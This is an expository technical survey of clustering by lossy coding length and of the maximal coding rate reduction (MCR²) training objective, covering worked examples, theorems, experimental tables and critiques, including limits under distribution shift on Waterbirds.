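Ma and colleagues work through two cases, each with two groups of equal size that are large enough that the codebooks add a negligible number of bits per vector. In the first case the groups are uncorrelated, meaning every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. Suppose one group lies along the horizontal axis of a plane and the other along the vertical axis, each with variance 63, and ε² = 2, so the noise variance is 1 per coordinate. Coding the groups separately takes ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits per vector plus a 1-bit group label, for a total of 4 bits. The combined data have variance 31.5 in both directions, so coding them together takes log₂ 32.5 = 5.02 bits per vector. The joint code is longer because it also covers the regions between the axes, where there are no data.

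In the second case, the two groups span the same subspace and have about the same covariance. If both lie along the horizontal axis, encoding a vector takes 3 bits whether or not we split the groups. Splitting them only adds the 1-bit label and a second copy of the same codebook.

Separating groups does not always shorten the code, even when they are perpendicular. With variances of 3 instead of 63, separate codes take 2 bits per vector and the joint code takes 1.32. The two code lengths are equal when the variance is about 13 times that of the noise. The tolerance therefore determines whether two perpendicular lines count as two groups or one.

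### The merging algorithm

Twenty points can be divided into groups in more than 5 × 10¹³ ways, so an exhaustive search is out of the question. Ma and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

1. Put every vector in a group of its own.
2. For every pair of groups, compute how much the segmented coding length would change if they merged.
3. Merge the pair that shortens the code most and go back to step 2. If no merge shortens it, stop.

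Two three-dimensional vectors of equal length, with d‖z‖²/ε² = 1,000, each take 4 × ½ log₂ 1,001 = 19.9 bits when coded separately, and three quarters of those bits are for the codebook. If the vectors are identical, merging them saves one codebook and one bit on each label, or 17 bits in all. If they are perpendicular, the merged group has a rate of log₂ 501 = 8.97 bits and a coding length of 44.8 bits, compared with 39.9 bits for the two separately. Merging therefore adds about 5 bits and saves only 2 on the labels, so the algorithm keeps the vectors separate.

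The stopping rule determines the number of groups and their dimensions, so the user does not specify either. The running time grows as m³ + m²d³. The m³ term comes from searching the table of pairs before each merge, and the m²d³ term comes from computing the determinants that fill and update the table. The algorithm took 11 seconds on a 1.6 GHz computer with 358 points in three dimensions. It never undoes a merge, so it can stop at a division that does not have the shortest code.

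### Hard and soft membership

Many clustering methods allow soft membership, in which a point might belong to one group with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. Ma and colleagues asked whether this could shorten the code further. Let πᵢⱼ be the probability that vector i belongs to group j. The expected size of the group is then m_j = Σᵢ πᵢⱼ, and each vector counts towards its covariance with weight πᵢⱼ. In large groups the codebook adds almost nothing per vector, which leaves an expected cost of

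Σ (m_j/m) [R_j + log₂(m/m_j)] bits per vector.

They prove that this code length is a concave function of the probabilities. The permitted probabilities form a polytope, a region with flat faces and corners, and a concave function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner. At each corner every πᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, so some hard assignment is at least as good as every soft one.

The theorem is about the minimum of the formula, which is only an upper bound on the bits required. The 2006 report calls hard grouping asymptotically optimal. The journal version, *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Coding and Compression* (2007), weakens this to "approximately", and Derksen, Ma and colleagues (2007), in a conference paper of the same title, say only that hard grouping minimises an upper bound. The weaker wording is correct because the formula counts all the bits of a label even when the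 encoder picks the group at random, although an encoder can let other data determine that choice and so recover some of the bits. Once those bits are subtracted, soft membership can take fewer bits than hard grouping.

Even with the theorem, the best division can be hard to find, because minimising a concave function over a polytope can take exponential time. The greedy algorithm is therefore still needed.

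### Tests on artificial data

Ma and colleagues tested the algorithm on five mixtures of subspaces, running 25 trials on each. They drew 100 points per dimension of each subspace from a ball of diameter 1, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and set ε to 0.04 as well. For comparison, they ran expectation-maximisation from random starting positions. This method alternates between fitting a Gaussian to each group and reassigning the points.

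| Dimensions of the subspaces | Dimension of the space | Correctly grouped, merging | Correctly grouped, expectation-maximisation | Largest ε that works ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 96.6% | 39.3% | 316 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 56 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 98.5% | 43.4% | 100 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 7 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 100 |
| 7, 5, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 98.0% | 42.3% | 5.6 |

The merging algorithm found the right number of groups, with the right dimensions, in every trial. Most of the points it misgrouped were near an intersection of subspaces, where noise can make a point take fewer bits to code with the wrong group. This probably explains the lowest score, because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line. A better search would not remove these errors, because the wrong label gives the shorter code.

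Expectation-maximisation from random starts is a weak baseline because it easily settles on a poor solution. A second comparison used a stronger method by Figueiredo and Jain, which also chooses the number of groups. On three ordinary Gaussians in a plane, their method found the right number in all 50 trials and the merging algorithm in 49. The merging algorithm was right much more often when the groups were nearly flat, as with lines and planes with little noise.

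The algorithm also tolerated many outliers. When 300 random points were added to 358 points from two lines and a plane, it still recovered the lines and the plane, and put the outliers in a fourth group. With 400 to 1,100 outliers, it found the lines but merged the plane with the outliers. With 1,200, it merged all the points into one group.

The algorithm failed when the points became too sparse. In one series, 1,200 points came from three subspaces, each with half as many dimensions as the surrounding space. The algorithm recovered the subspaces when the surrounding space had up to 56 dimensions, but not beyond. In the failures, the true division had a shorter code than the one the algorithm returned, so the fault lay in the greedy search rather than in the use of code length to compare divisions.

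### How the number of groups depends on ε

Ma and colleagues varied ε over several orders of magnitude for another sample of 358 points from two lines and a plane, with a noise level of 0.05. At the smallest values, every point stayed in its own group. As ε grew, all the points joined a single three-dimensional group. The number of groups rose to three, the correct number, when ε was near the noise level. It fell back to one at large ε, because the shortest description then put every point at the origin. The number of groups changed abruptly at a few critical values of ε and stayed constant between them, a pattern they compare to phase transitions in physics.

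The phase in which each point forms its own group seems to result from the search method, not the code-length criterion. When ε is small, halving it in three dimensions adds about 4 bits for a vector stored alone (1 for the vector and 3 for its codebook) but only about 3 bits per vector in one large group. One large group therefore has the shorter code once ε is small enough. The algorithm cannot reach that grouping because, at such tolerances, merging two single points that are not parallel lengthens the code. In a separate test with four subspaces in 40 dimensions, Ma and colleagues also found that the algorithm could miss the shortest code when ε was very small.

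In the main simulations they knew the noise level and could set ε to match it. With real data the user has to choose ε. They mention that adding a penalty of md log ε to the code length could select ε automatically, but they left ε as a free parameter, partly so that users could examine groupings at several scales. A wide stable range, such as the factor of 316 in the first mixture, makes the choice easy. In the fifth mixture the range was only a factor of 5.6, and a user who didn't know the answer could easily miss it.

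### Images and gene expression

Ma and colleagues applied the algorithm to measurements of gene activity at 19 points in an experiment on anthrax bacteria. They took a random 600 of the 13,872 genes, set ε = 1 and obtained three groups. The evidence that these groups are meaningful is that three distinct patterns are visible when the rows of the data are reordered by group.

They also divided photographs into regions. Each pixel's feature vector held the colours in the surrounding 8 × 8 window as 192 numbers, which they reduced to 8 by keeping the directions of greatest variance. A 480 × 320 photograph has 153,600 such vectors, too many for the algorithm, so they clustered 1,000 of them and assigned the rest to the nearest group. A later version started from small uniform patches and merged only neighbouring ones. *Unsupervised Segmentation of Natural Images via Lossy Data Compression* developed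 this approach and reported that it compared favourably with other methods on the Berkeley database of photographs that several people had divided into regions by hand.

In *Segmentation of Natural Images by Texture and Boundary Compression*, Mobahi, Rao and colleagues (2010) identified two ways that method miscounted the bits in an image. It coded the window around every pixel, so overlapping windows stored the same colours many times. It also coded each pixel's label separately, although neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same region. Their method counts only as many windows as would tile a region without overlap, and replaces the labels with a code for the region's boundary. The code records changes of direction along the boundary. In regions drawn by people, 58.5% of steps continue straight ahead. The paper's reported frequencies imply about 1.65 bits per step, compared with 3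 bits for a plain code of eight directions.

They compared seven methods on 100 test photographs, using three measures of agreement with the human divisions. The Rand index is the probability that two divisions agree on whether a random pair of pixels belongs together. Variation of information is the information the two divisions do not share, and the F-measure compares their boundaries.

| Method | Rand index (higher is better) | Variation of information (lower is better) | F-measure (higher is better) |
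|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 0.868 | 1.163 | 0.787 |
| Coding length with boundary code | 0.807 | 1.705 | 0.647 |
| Ultrametric contour maps | 0.796 | 1.715 | 0.706 |
| Mean shift | 0.772 | 2.004 | 0.600 |
| Earlier coding-length method | 0.755 | 1.897 | 0.595 |

The earlier method came third of the seven on variation of information but sixth on the Rand index, so whether it compares favourably depends on the measure. The new method came first on both. Better counting of bits cannot be the only reason for the improvement, because Mobahi and colleagues also used several window sizes and chose ε separately for each photograph.

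The researchers found that no single ε suited all images. Low values gave better regions in some photographs and high values in others, so they trained a regression to predict ε from an image's contrast, using human divisions of 200 training photographs. Computing the score requires no labels once ε is chosen, but here they needed labels to choose it. Some remaining failures came from the assumption that each region's texture is roughly Gaussian. Patterns of lines and curves violate this assumption, and shadows can split one surface into several regions. The method also failed on camouflaged animals, whose texture resembles the background.

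In *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction*, Chu, Tong and colleagues (2023) later used the segmented coding length to choose the number of groups in a neural network's features. They trained additional layers on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then divided the resulting features into k groups for a range of k and compared the code lengths. The code was shortest with 10 groups for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and with 20 groups for CIFAR-100, matching the 20 broader categories that contain its 100 classes.

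Chu and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the coding rate. This doubles the weight of the feature bits relative to the label bits, which favours more groups. Their algorithm calls for the number of groups that minimises the code length, but they describe the number they chose as the elbow of the curve, a looser criterion. They had also trained the added layers to place different groups in perpendicular subspaces, so the features already had the structure that the score assumes.

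## Scoring labelled features by coding rate reduction

Ma and colleagues kept the features fixed and compared ways of grouping them. If labels already give the groups, the same coding rates can compare features instead. In 2020, *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* turned this comparison into a training objective called maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². Features score well if they take many bits to encode as a whole but few bits within each class. With the m_j features of class j as the columns of Z_j, the score is the rate reduction

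ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (m_j/m) R(Z_j).

Both terms use the log-determinant formula with the same ε, but the formula for class j uses m_j in place of m. ΔR is never negative, and it is zero only if the matrix Z_jZ_jᵀ/m_j is the same for every class.

### Two classes in four dimensions

Suppose the features have four dimensions and length 1, and there are two classes of equal size. If the two classes lie along perpendicular lines, the features as a whole have variance ½ in each of two directions. At ε² = 0.5 the ratio d/ε² is 8, so coding them takes 2 × ½ log₂(1 + 8 × ½) = 2.322 bits. Each class has variance 1 in one direction, so coding it takes ½ log₂ 9 = 1.585 bits. The rate reduction is therefore 2.322 − 1.585 = 0.737 bits. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

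| Arrangement | R, all features (ε² = 0.5) | R, average class (ε² = 0.5) | ΔR at ε² = 0.5 | ΔR at ε² = 1 | ΔR at ε² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors identical | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both classes spread over all four directions | 3.170 | 3.170 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One direction per class | 2.322 | 1.585 | 0.737 | 0.424 | 0.208 |
| Two directions per class | 3.170 | 2.322 | 0.848 | 0.415 | 0.170 |

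The second and fourth arrangements have the same overall coding rate, although one mixes the classes completely and the other keeps them in perpendicular planes. Subtracting the class rates distinguishes them. A second direction per class raises the score at a tolerance of ε² = 0.5 but lowers it at ε² = 2.

The score also depends on the scale of the features, so MCR² fixes that scale. Doubling the length of every vector in the last arrangement raises ΔR at ε² = 0.5 from 0.848 to 2.252 bits, although the classes are no easier to tell apart.

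ΔR can be zero even when classes are well separated. If every vector of one class equals u and every vector of the other equals −u, a linear classifier can separate them without error, but ZZᵀ is the same for u and −u, so ΔR is 0. ΔR is higher when classes occupy different directions, and it treats u and −u as the same direction.

ΔR resembles information gain, the mutual information between features and labels, but it can be far larger. With two equally likely labels, the mutual information is at most 1 bit. With two directions per class, however, ΔR is 5.67 bits at ε² = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. The first term also includes bits for the empty space between the two planes. Separating the classes into perpendicular subspaces enlarges that space, which is why maximizing ΔR favours this arrangement.

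### The theorem on the optimum

*Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* includes a theorem about the features that maximise ΔR. It assumes that class j may use at most d_j dimensions, that these limits add up to no more than d, and that the squared lengths in each class sum to m_j. It also requires a sufficiently strict tolerance,

ε⁴ < (m_j/m)(d/d_j)² for every class j.

The theorem states that at the maximum the classes lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces and each class uses all of its d_j dimensions. The variance within a class is equal in every direction, except that one direction may have less.

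The perpendicularity follows from an upper bound on the coding rate of all the features. The bound is the sum, over the classes, of ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) Z_jZ_jᵀ), and the rate reaches it only when the classes are perpendicular. If they are not, we can rotate each class into its own subspace, which raises the overall rate and leaves every class rate unchanged.

Once the classes are perpendicular, ΔR is a sum over individual directions. A direction in which class j has variance λ contributes

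½ log₂(1 + πλd/ε²) − (π/2) log₂(1 + λd/ε²), where π = m_j/m.

For small λ, the two terms cancel to first order, so a little variance in a new direction contributes almost nothing. For large λ, the contribution is concave, which favours spreading the variance evenly. The condition on ε ensures that an even split over d_j directions lies in the concave part.

That condition makes the even split better than any small departure from it, but using fewer directions can still score higher. In the four-dimensional example with d_j = 2, the condition is ε² < 1.41. At ε² = 1, which satisfies it, one direction per class scores 0.424 bits and two score 0.415. Two directions score higher only when ε² is below about 0.92. The published proof misses this case because of a sign error. It rules out unused directions with the optimality condition for minimising a function, but the problem is to maximise one.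 The conclusion still holds for a small enough ε, because each extra direction then adds roughly ((1 − π)/2) log₂(1/ε²) bits.

Gradual training may not spread a class over more directions, even where doing so would increase ΔR. Suppose ε² = 0.5 and each class starts with all its variance in one direction. Moving 5% of that variance to a second direction lowers ΔR from 0.737 to 0.731 bits, but moving 10% raises it to 0.745, and an even split raises it to 0.848. An optimiser that takes small uphill steps would therefore stay at the starting point.

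### Why keep differences within a class?

The usual objective for training a classifier is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It constrains the features only through these probabilities. *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the features of each class in the last hidden layer converge to a single point as the loss approaches zero, while the classes remain apart. This is called neural collapse. It does no harm if only the label is needed, because cross-entropy measures that task directly and the differences between two photographs of dogs are irrelevant when the answer is "dog" for both.

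The information bottleneck makes discarding such differences an explicit aim. It maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z), with β > 0,

where X is the input, Y the label and Z the features. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises all information about the input. With two equally likely labels that the input determines, and β below 1, the best features carry exactly 1 bit, the label itself. The argument for this is that a classifier has no use for anything else, and extra detail gives it more opportunity to fit accidents of the training set.

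MCR² favours keeping features varied within each class because they may have later uses. A user might want to distinguish breeds of dog, which isn't possible if the features have converged to one point per class. Its proponents also argue that a network which only fits labels will fit wrong ones too, so they treat labels as side information for deciding which features to compress together.

Which preference is right depends largely on whether the later task is known. A high ΔR does not guarantee that the variation within a class is useful, because the formula contains only the features and labels, not the inputs. Randomly swapping feature vectors among the photographs of dogs would leave ΔR unchanged. Evidence that the variation is meaningful therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as inspecting the images. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* shows that pictures of birds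 or ships whose features lie closest to the same principal direction tend to share shape, texture and style.

### The first experiments on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 photographs. They used 128-dimensional features of unit length and set ε² to 0.5. To classify a new photograph, they described each class by its mean and first 30 principal directions and chose the class whose subspace was nearest to the photograph's feature vector.

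This gave 92.2% accuracy. The features of each class occupied about a dozen dimensions, and the features of all ten classes together occupied nearly 120 of the 128. The objective therefore produced the geometry the theorem describes. With cross-entropy, the features of the whole dataset occupied slightly more than 10 dimensions.

The paper's most often quoted score comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones.

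| Share of corrupted labels | Cross-entropy | MCR² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 84.3% |

The difference at 50% is large, and it persists at other tolerances, with MCR² reaching 83.7% at ε² = 0.75 and 84.5% at ε² = 1.0. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. The main text describes the training parameters as exactly the same, while the appendix lists a learning rate of 0.1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data) for cross-entropy, against 0.01 and 500 epochs for the main MCR² setting. These choices probably affect cross-entropy's result under heavy noise, because a network can learn to reproduce even random labels. The table also gives only one number per setting, without the variation between runs.

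The paper does not explain why MCR² should resist wrong labels. One possible reason is that a single image can add an unlimited amount to the cross-entropy loss, so long training eventually fits the mislabelled images one by one. In MCR², an image affects the score only through the covariance of its class, where it is one of about a hundred vectors in a batch. Baek and colleagues repeat the claim that MCR² is robust to wrong labels, and present this as an advantage, but their experiments use clean labels and so do not test it.

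### Clustering without labels

The researchers also tried the objective without labels. For each batch of 20 photographs, they made 50 altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping and changing the colours, and treated those copies as a class. After training, they clustered the features with a separate algorithm and compared the clusters with the true categories.

On CIFAR-10 the plain objective gave 57.0% accuracy, below the 62.3% of the best earlier method in the comparison. The coding rate of all the features rose quickly, and training then stalled at a local maximum. The researchers responded by replacing the first term with

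(1/(2γ₁)) log det(I + γ₂ (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ), with γ₁ = γ₂ = 20.

The modified objective divides the overall rate by 20 and computes it with one-twentieth of the tolerance for squared error. With this change, the features contracted first and expanded later, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad categories, accuracy was 34.7%, against 32.7% for the best earlier method. On the STL-10 photographs, it was 49.1%, against 48.2%.

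The result supports the modified objective more than ΔR itself. The objective also doesn't match the test, because it treats every photograph as its own class. The features of two cat pictures in the same batch should move apart just as those of a cat and a lorry should, and a perfect score would make them perpendicular. Any tendency of cats to cluster must therefore come from the network or from incomplete training, and the paper lists the reason for its success as an open question.

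### Reducing the cost

With k classes, ΔR needs k + 1 determinants at every training step, and each takes time proportional to the cube of d or of the number of vectors, whichever is smaller. This limited early work to datasets with few classes. Baek and colleagues replace the k class determinants with an expression that is cheaper to compute. It rests on an identity for any covariance-like matrix M and any c ≥ 0:

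log det(I + cM) = min Σ log(1 + c‖uᵢ‖²), over all vectors uᵢ with Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ = M.

The minimum occurs when the vectors uᵢ lie along the principal directions of M. Suppose M has variance 3 in a single direction and c = 1. One vector of squared length 3 gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the correct value. Two vectors of squared length 1.5 in the same direction give 2 log₂ 2.5 = 2.64 bits.

To use this in training, Baek and colleagues keep one dictionary of unit vectors for all classes. Each class has a non-negative weight for each vector, and the weighted vectors approximate the class's covariance. The class's coding rate is then a sum of ordinary logarithms of its weights, so the only determinant left to compute is the one for the whole dataset. A penalty keeps the approximation close to the true covariance, and the method recomputes the dictionary from the actual principal directions every 50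 epochs.

The time per epoch fell from 157 to 31 seconds on CIFAR-100 and from 528 to 44 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy also improved, but it did not consistently rise with the score that both versions are meant to maximise. In the table, ΔR is in nats, and the stronger recipe uses a modified network, more varied training images and a better learning-rate schedule.

| Training | ΔR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ΔR, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
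|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCR² | 226.1 | 24.2% | 227.6 | 13.2% |
| Variational MCR² | 218.0 | 58.7% | 231.2 | 26.7% |
| Cross-entropy | – | 58.4% | – | 19.1% |
| Variational MCR², stronger recipe | 130.2 | 69.5% | 135.0 | 41.9% |
| Cross-entropy, stronger recipe | – | 71.5% | – | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-100, ranking the three MCR² runs by ΔR gives the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. With the simple recipe, the variational form matched cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and beat it on Tiny ImageNet. With the stronger recipe, cross-entropy did better on both datasets. This last comparison somewhat favours cross-entropy, because Baek and colleagues report cross-entropy's best test accuracy over all epochs but evaluate MCR² only at the end, with settings they did not tune thoroughly.

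### Too few vectors per class

The small-sample bias of the coding rate probably explains how the plain objective could score 226 nats with an accuracy of 24%. A batch of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images has only about 20 per class, far fewer than the 500 feature dimensions, so each class looks compact whatever the network has learned. Random unit vectors would score about 220 nats on such a batch, so the reported value is barely better than random if it comes from training batches. This explanation fits the failed runs, in which Baek and colleagues observed that the overall rate rose rapidly, the class rates did not fall, and the features showed no visible separation by class.

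A simulation in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* shows the same effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 random unit vectors in 512 dimensions to ten classes. With unlimited data, ΔR would be zero, but this sample scored 360 nats, more than the 338 nats of ten perpendicular 30-dimensional subspaces. In 128 dimensions, the random vectors scored 39 nats, below the 117 nats of ten perpendicular 12-dimensional subspaces.

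The training results follow this pattern. With 512-dimensional features, raising the batch size from 1,000 to 2,000 increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 92.5%. With 128 dimensions, cutting the batch size from 1,000 to 500 reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 82.3%. Anyone who uses ΔR as a score can check for this problem by recomputing it with shuffled labels, since only the excess over the shuffled value is evidence of class structure.

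### The landscape of maxima

The 2020 theorem concerns only the best possible features. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes where training can end up. It replaces the fixed feature length with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared lengths, and treats the features as free variables instead of outputs of a network.

For λ below an explicit limit, the classes are perpendicular at every local maximum, and the variance within each class is equal in all the directions it uses. A class can use any number of directions that fits, including zero. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the objective has positive curvature in some direction, so gradient ascent from a random start almost surely reaches a local maximum. Training should therefore find perpendicular classes, but their features may not fill the space.

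The best of these maxima do fill it, which can be undesirable when classes differ in size. The formula for ΔR gives the rate of a small class a small weight, so assigning a direction to a small class subtracts less from ΔR than assigning it to a large one. At the global maximum, the smallest classes take as many dimensions as they can, and the largest may get none, with all their features at the origin. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with 100 dimensions and classes of 30, 40, 60 and 70 vectors. Their theorem implies that the global maximum gives these classes 30, 40, 30 and 0 dimensions. The run instead ended at a local maximum with 24, 27, 26 and 23, which is more useful. The original constraint fixes the total squared length of each class, so no class can collapse to the origin.

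They also trained networks on balanced subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 images. On 1,500 MNIST handwritten digits from six classes, the network reached 38.96, equal to the theoretical maximum to two decimals. Networks can thus optimise the penalised objective almost perfectly on their training images, but the experiment did not test classification of new images.

A follow-up paper, *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), explains why the last stage of training is fast. Near a maximum, the distance to the nearest maximum is at most a constant times the length of the gradient, so each step of gradient ascent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall. The result again applies to free features, though the paper extends it to networks under further assumptions. Its example needs at least as many parameters as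 there are feature coordinates in the whole training set.

The same paper compares the objective with the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on fixed features, on MNIST. Before training, the objective was 0.0009, but the probe already classified 84.9% of test digits correctly. Features can therefore score near zero on the objective even when a linear classifier can predict most of the labels from them.

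Wang and colleagues compared three optimisers during training, from the same starting point, and concluded that faster progress on the objective tends to accompany better accuracy. Their results for AdamW support this, since it had the highest accuracy throughout and the highest objective at four of the five checkpoints after the start. But RMSProp had a higher objective than AdaGrad and a lower accuracy at all five. At the first checkpoint, after 200 steps, RMSProp had an objective of 10.02 and an accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 9.85 and 95.5% for AdaGrad.

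### Learning across separate datasets

Recent work applies MCR² to new kinds of data more often than it tests the measure itself. In 2025, for example, Meng and colleagues used a version for sequences to divide recordings of human motion into separate actions. Other work uses MCR² to train models on data held by several devices that cannot pool it.

ΔR is difficult to maximise when the data is spread across devices, because it depends on the covariance of all the features together and is not a sum over devices. In *Federated Representation Learning via Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, Cerviño, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2022) have each device improve ΔR on its own data while a server periodically averages the network weights. Their theorem about the optimum applies to the pooled features, but each update uses only one device's features. Averaging weights also requires every device to run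 the same network.

*Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Tian, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2026) removes that requirement. It uses MCR² because neural collapse under conventional training erases differences within a class that later tasks may need. When all devices have the same covariance, the coding rate of the pooled features equals the weighted average of the devices' rates. For data with the same distribution on every device, the method therefore requires neighbouring devices to agree on the covariance of each class, so that the objective splits into one part per device. Devices exchange these d × d matrices instead of network weights. With 128-dimensional features and ten classes, each exchange contains 163,840 numbers, regardless of the size or design of the networks.

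## Near-optimal scores that fail when the data shift

The CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests of MCR² drew training and test images from the same distribution, but data often change once a model is in use. A network trained to recognise camels from photographs taken in deserts may have learned to recognise sand instead, and it will then fail on a camel in a meadow. Sand is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove that even a rate reduction arbitrarily close to the best possible does not guarantee correct predictions when the correlation between a spurious feature and the label changes.

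### The Waterbirds test

The first experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background. The exceptions among the 4,795 training images are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

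Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with MCR² from random starting weights, using 128-dimensional features of unit length and ε² = 1. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features of the training images and tested it on images of birds against the wrong background.

| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 10.9% |
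| Both groups | 2,897 | 46.8% |

The paper compares the overall figure with the 50% expected from random guessing. That baseline is too low, because always answering "landbird" would score 77.8% on these images. The classifier may also favour that answer because 77% of the training images show landbirds.

The classifier assigned the label "waterbird" to 42.9% of the landbirds on water but to only 10.9% of the waterbirds on land. A general bias toward one label cannot explain this difference, and a classifier that relied on the bird and ignored the background would have assigned "waterbird" more often to the waterbirds. The background therefore influenced the labels more than the bird did.

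The experiment is weaker evidence about the score itself, because it is a single run and the paper reports neither the accuracy on matching backgrounds nor the rate reduction the encoder reached. Training also used batches of 128 images, with about 30 waterbirds in each, so the small-sample bias of the coding rate is large. Random unit vectors would score about 6.6 bits on such a batch, compared with about 10 bits for two perpendicular classes that together fill the space. This bias may be part of the reason the encoder learned poor features. Zhou and colleagues use the result as motivation and base their main argument on a model simple enough to solve exactly.

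### A stable feature and an environmental feature

In the model, the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each input has two binary features. The stable feature C represents the shape of the bird and always equals the label. The environmental feature S represents the background and differs from the label with probability δ. An environment is a data source with its own value of δ. An encoder maps each input to a unit vector in the plane, so d = 2.

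The best possible rate reduction follows from two bounds. The features as a whole take the most bits when their variance is equal in both directions, which gives a coding rate of log₂(1 + 1/ε²). A class takes the fewest bits when it lies on a single line, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 2/ε²). The maximum is therefore

ΔR* = log₂(1 + 1/ε²) − ½ log₂(1 + 2/ε²),

and an encoder reaches it only if each class lies on one line and the two lines are perpendicular. At ε² = 0.5 this is log₂ 3 − ½ log₂ 5 = 0.424 bits. An encoder that sends C = 0 to (1, 0) and C = 1 to (0, 1) reaches the maximum in every environment.

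Now suppose that the encoder uses S in the same way and ignores C. If S is wrong 1% of the time, class 0 has 99% of its variance in the first direction and 1% in the second. Its coding rate is ½ log₂(4.96 × 1.04) = 1.183 bits, slightly more than the 1.161 bits for a single line. Class 1 has the same rate with the directions exchanged. The features as a whole still take 1.585 bits, so the rate reduction is 0.402 bits. In general, with a = d/ε², the environmental encoder falls short of the maximum by

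½ log₂(1 + (a²/(1 + a)) δ(1 − δ)) bits.

The best classifier for these features outputs the value of S, so it errs 1% of the time in training. If the correlation then reverses and S is wrong 99% of the time, its error rate rises to 99%. A classifier that used C would still make no errors.

The rate reduction on the new data is again 0.402 bits, because the reversal swaps the covariances of the two classes and the formula adds up their rates regardless of which label belongs to which direction. The term δ(1 − δ) has the same value for δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99. The features still separate the classes, and a classifier refitted to labelled data from the new environment would be right 99% of the time. Without labels, however, nobody could detect the change from the features, because half of them lie in each direction both before and after the reversal.

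| S wrong in training | ΔR, before and after reversal (ε² = 0.5) | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.424 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.422 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.402 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.322 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.241 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.085 | 75% |

The general theorem holds for any fixed ε and any finite number of training environments. For any positive gap, however small, there are environments in which the environmental encoder scores within that gap of the maximum but its classifier gets almost every example wrong after a reversal. All four combinations of C and S occur both in training and after the reversal, so the failure does not depend on inputs that were impossible during training.

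The theorem fixes the tolerance ε first and then chooses δ. If we instead fix δ and shrink ε, the shortcut becomes easier to detect. When S is wrong 1% of the time and ε² = 0.005, the maximum score is 3.33 bits and the environmental encoder scores only 2.17. As ε shrinks further, the maximum grows without limit, while the environmental encoder never exceeds 2.33 bits. A stricter tolerance gives rare exceptions more weight, but for any given ε, a sufficiently reliable shortcut still scores nearly as well as the stable feature.

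### Exact optima and the size of the shift

If S always matches the label in training, the two features are identical throughout the training data, so no score computed from those data could distinguish them. Both encoders reach the maximum exactly, but a complete reversal makes every prediction of the environmental classifier wrong.

Zhou and colleagues show that, in this model, an encoder that reaches the exact maximum is robust to data shift if S is sometimes wrong in training. To reach the maximum, the encoder must place every input that can occur on the line of its own class, including inputs where S is wrong. An unrestricted classifier then learns the correct label for all four combinations of class and S, and stays correct however their frequencies change.

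They add that a linear classifier may not be able to do this, since the coding rate does not distinguish a vector from its negative. Suppose an encoder sends class 0 to (1, 0) when S matches the label and to (−1, 0) when it does not, and sends class 1 to (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same way. This encoder achieves the maximum rate reduction, but no straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier gets only three of the four points right. If S is wrong for 1% of training examples, the classifier's error is 0.5% in training and 49.5% after the reversal. A perfect rate-reduction score therefore does not guarantee that the kind of classifier used in the Waterbirds test will stay accurate when the data shift.

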